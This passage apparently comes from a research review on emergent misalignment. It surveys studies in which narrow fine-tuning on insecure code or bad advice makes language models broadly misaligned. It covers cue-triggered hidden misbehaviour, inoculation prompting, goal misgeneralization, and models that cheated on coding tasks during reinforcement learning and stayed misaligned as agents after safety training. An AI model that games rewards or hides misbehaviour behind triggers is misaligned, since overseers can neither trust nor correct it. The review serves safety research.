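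The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two were clearly more misaligned in both of their runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on bad medical advice affected all 12, but many of the test questions were about harm and safety, which is close to what models learn from that data.

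Their checkpoints also suggest that broad responses do not always come first. In the seven runs where insecure code caused broad misbehavior, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the misbehavior became statistically significant. With medical advice, broad misbehavior appeared much earlier, after about 39 percent of training. Schreiber and Goldstein distinguish models that solve the task and then generalize from models that generalize from the start. In two of the code runs, general truthfulness declined before the model had learned a tenth of the task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that insecure code may appear slightly before broad misbehavior.

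Some of the delay could come from measuring misbehavior as the percentage of answers that are misaligned. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −6 and rise steadily to 0 during training. The model then gives misaligned answers about 5 percent of the time halfway through and 50 percent of the time at the end. A general tendency that has grown since the first step can therefore seem to emerge late.

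More training on the same narrow data does not make the broad tendency specific to its context. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that constrains selected internal features during fine-tuning. The method suppressed broad misbehavior for one pass through the data, but the misbehavior eventually returned when training continued.

### A general solution and a narrow one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied why a model trained only on bad medical advice also gives misaligned answers to general questions. They compared this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model gives bad advice only about medicine. In early versions of the experiments, they fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers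 to about 40 percent of general ones.

To obtain the narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. They applied it only to questions in other domains. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could represent and learn the narrow behavior, but did not do so without the penalty.

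The general solution fitted the medical training data better than the narrow one, and with a smaller change to the model. This held for all three kinds of change tested, each in layer 24: a single vector added to the layer's activity, a rank-one change to its weights, and a rank-32 change. The narrow solution also got worse faster when the same relative amount of random noise was added to both. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

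The small model with G and N reproduces some of this. The general weight has to change by only ⅓ to reach full strength on medical questions, while the medical weight has to change by 1. Noise of 10 percent in the perpendicular direction then shifts the general solution's output by about 0.03 and the narrow solution's by 0.3. In this model, stability follows from efficiency, so the two are not independent pieces of evidence.

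The model can return to the general solution only if training keeps changing it after it has found a perfect narrow solution. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, allows this because more confidence in the training answers always lowers the loss a little further. With squared error, the model would stay at the narrow solution because there would be no error left to reduce. In the example, nine tenths of any further gain in confidence would come from strengthening the general tendency, because α² is nine times β².

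Cross-entropy may also explain why the general solution fits better. A narrow rule depends on classifying each question as medical or not, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a rule gives the bad answer a probability of 99 percent on questions it classifies as medical and 1 percent on all others. If it misclassifies one training question in a thousand, its average loss is 0.015, compared with 0.010 for a rule that gives the bad answer 99 percent on every question. A language model should recognize medical questions quite reliably, though, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

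### What corresponds to a singular value

Training moves faster along an efficient direction because a given change in the weights lowers the loss more. The same is true of a mode with a large singular value, so "efficient" and "strong" mean nearly the same thing in this respect.

The difference is that a mode's strength, its singular value, comes from the training data, whereas α in the small model is a property of the network before fine-tuning begins. The medical data contain no political questions or requests for a dinner guest list, so they cannot strengthen a tendency that covers those subjects. Soligo and colleagues report that the general direction also has more influence on pretraining text, which suggests that the model formed it during pretraining, perhaps because texts by or about bad characters tend to be bad in several ways at once.

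The experiment shows how training uses a broad tendency that a model can already represent. It doesn't show that a network forms broad tendencies before narrow ones. It also adds no evidence for the safety argument's assumption that a tendency becomes general because many tasks reward it. In this experiment, though, a single task was enough to make a tendency general.

### Disputes over the general solution

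Soligo and colleagues also report that models fine-tuned on different data sets converge on the same direction for general misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model (1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The convergence Soligo and colleagues found seems to depend on the data sets sharing a format, in this case people asking for advice. Rewriting the same content in another format cut misalignment by about half.

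They also found less misbehavior on test prompts that were farther from the training prompts. They measured this distance for 822 test prompts, using the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and later misbehavior averaged −0.73. That figure overstates how well distance predicts the response to a single prompt, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model. Even so, a general tendency appears to be partly specific to its context before any further training refines it.

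*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism that would produce such a gradient. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. When training strengthens one feature, another whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it gets about 30 percent of the increase. The paper found that features linked to the harmful training data were closer to features for harmful behavior than features linked to harmless data were. Removing the training samples nearest to the harmful features lowered misalignment by 34.5 percent, more than removing random samples did.

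This is compatible with the finding that the narrow solution is less efficient. Avoiding the neighboring feature means giving up the part of the change that points toward it, so the rest has to be about 5 percent larger to have the same effect. That increase is small for one neighbor, but avoiding many at once could require a much larger one. On this account, the model need not contain anything like a single decision to be bad.

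Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether a different course of training would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. On their larger sets of questions, no run beat another by more than about 4 points out of 100 on alignment while also having a lower training loss. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach by accident. However, Zhang and colleagues changed only the schedule, so their result doesn't show what effect different data would have.

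They also found that the model's activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning predicted between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores afterward. The training data must matter too, because different data sets affected answers to different questions.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the most skeptical study. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples appeared to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again. They also could not reproduce a sudden turn in the weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment.

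Rao and colleagues did not train a narrow solution, so their results do not affect the comparison of efficiency. They do undermine the idea that a few good examples can permanently remove a broad tendency. But the test was small, with eight questions and 50 answers to each. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds the same weakness in much of this research.

### Showing a model where the behavior is wrong

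If refinement needs examples in which the broad response is wrong, adding such examples should help. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) mixed 5 percent ordinary, harmless conversations into four harmful data sets. They chose conversations that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. They also tested a KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers a 7-billion-parameter model gave to general questions and to questions from the training domain.

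| Training data | General: no defense | General: added data | General: KL penalty | Domain: no defense | Domain: added data | Domain: KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 6.6 |

The added data removed about 94 percent of the broad misbehavior and left the narrow behavior intact, as the linear theory would predict. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in all four domains.

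The KL penalty used by Kaczér and colleagues suppressed both the broad and the narrow behavior, whereas the one used by Soligo and colleagues suppressed only the broad behavior. This is probably because Kaczér and colleagues penalized changes in the model's outputs on the harmful training questions themselves, so the penalty carried no information about where the behavior was wrong. Their penalty also kept the model from learning a form of arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, but it did not interfere with answering questions in Faroese.

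Mixing does not always work this well. In their early experiments, Soligo and colleagues mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, and the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. The broad misbehavior disappeared completely when good examples outnumbered bad ones 12 to 1, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time. The results disagree partly because the standards differ, since Kaczér and colleagues reduced the misbehavior to around 1 percent, not zero. The choice of good examples may explain the rest.

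### Removed or confined?

A model that passes a general test may still have the broad tendency in contexts that nobody tested. Soligo and colleagues saw a sign of this when they used a weaker penalty. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but scaling up its weight change brought the broad misbehavior back. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the weight change did not bring it back.

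Dubiński and colleagues looked for the tendency by changing the prompts. They trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, then asked them ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data.

| Model and training | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, prompt with a cue |
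|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mix | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code in the mix | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the last row, the cue was a sentence about preparing material for a class.

With the cue, the models wrote insecure code and also showed the whole range of bad behavior on subjects unrelated to programming. The models had learned from the mixed data when to behave badly, but the range of their bad behavior had not narrowed. This is to be expected, because the harmless conversations showed that bad answers were wrong in ordinary chat, but no example combined the look of a coding task with a good answer about something else.

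The third row is more encouraging than the others. Dubiński and colleagues stress that some misalignment survived the later training, and two of the eight questions accounted for much of it. But the rate of 0.41 percent is far below the 65 percent that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o with a coding cue and no later training. The result probably differs from mixing because the later training no longer rewarded the bad behavior. In a mixture, every batch that contains insecure code strengthens the tendency again in its own context.

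Another method, inoculation prompting, deliberately ties bad behavior to a stated context. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the behavior or excuses it, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will associate the behavior with the instruction. In one test, a model trained on 90 examples that matched details of Hitler's life called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt used the format of those examples. When training included an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the instruction again at test time, the rate was close to 100 percent.

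Such a condition is hard to state in words. Telling the inoculated models *never* to adopt an unexpected character also made them adopt the Hitler character again in many cases. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive more of the behavior when the internal activity they produce in the model is closer to that produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the instruction with an invented word, but other prompts could still produce the behavior, as could negating the instruction. Because a trigger that works by similarity has no clear boundary, developers cannot rule it out by testing a few phrases.

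Some kinds of training produce less conditional misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the prompt included the instruction used in training, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6 percent if it had written them itself. In a different model, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Reinforcement learning usually trains language models on their own answers and includes written reasoning, so it may also produce less conditional misbehavior, but these experiments used only supervised training.

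### Agents trained on reward

The clearest case of an agent moving from a general policy to a specific one is still the gridworld network that first went up and left wherever the cheese was and later went straight to the cheese. It met all the conditions for refinement, since the cheese was often somewhere other than the upper left, the network's input showed where it was, and training continued long after the general policy had stopped improving.

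Other agents keep the general policy when the first of these conditions fails. In one game from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps of an episode. Agents trained only on those steps kept preferring shields when no monsters were left, but agents trained on 100-step episodes learned to switch to apples. In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the end of the level, and agents learn to run to the end whether or not the coin is there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the more often the coin was somewhere else during training, the less often agents did this. Both studies compare fully trained agents, so they show that the data matter but not how any one agent changed over time.

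*QMP* (2023) does follow agents over time. It trains a separate policy for each task and lets each task borrow actions from the others' policies. Borrowing declined over training as each policy got better at its own task, and tasks borrowed least from policies whose goals conflicted with theirs. This looks like refinement, but the method's built-in switch between separate policies made it easy, and a single network would have to develop its own. In language-model agents, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compared behavior before and after reinforcement learning, and the results suggest that training mainly changed which existing skills the model used on which tasks. With only two points in time, the comparison cannot show whether the model first used the same skills on every task.

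Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give the best evidence against the idea that broad tendencies automatically become specific to their context. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a different object. They then tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Agents trained on a second object still favored features of the first, even features the second lacked. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents favored that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features.

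During the second stage, however, each maze contained only the new object. The agent never lost reward by favoring the old one, so training created no pressure to remove the preference. If the mazes had contained both objects, an agent that chose the old one would have lost reward. Correction could still be slow, as in the example with eight common contexts and two exceptions.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar result from a realistic training run at Anthropic, where models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat prompts then reduced misbehavior in chat to zero, but up to 70 percent of the misbehavior remained on tests where the model worked as an agent.
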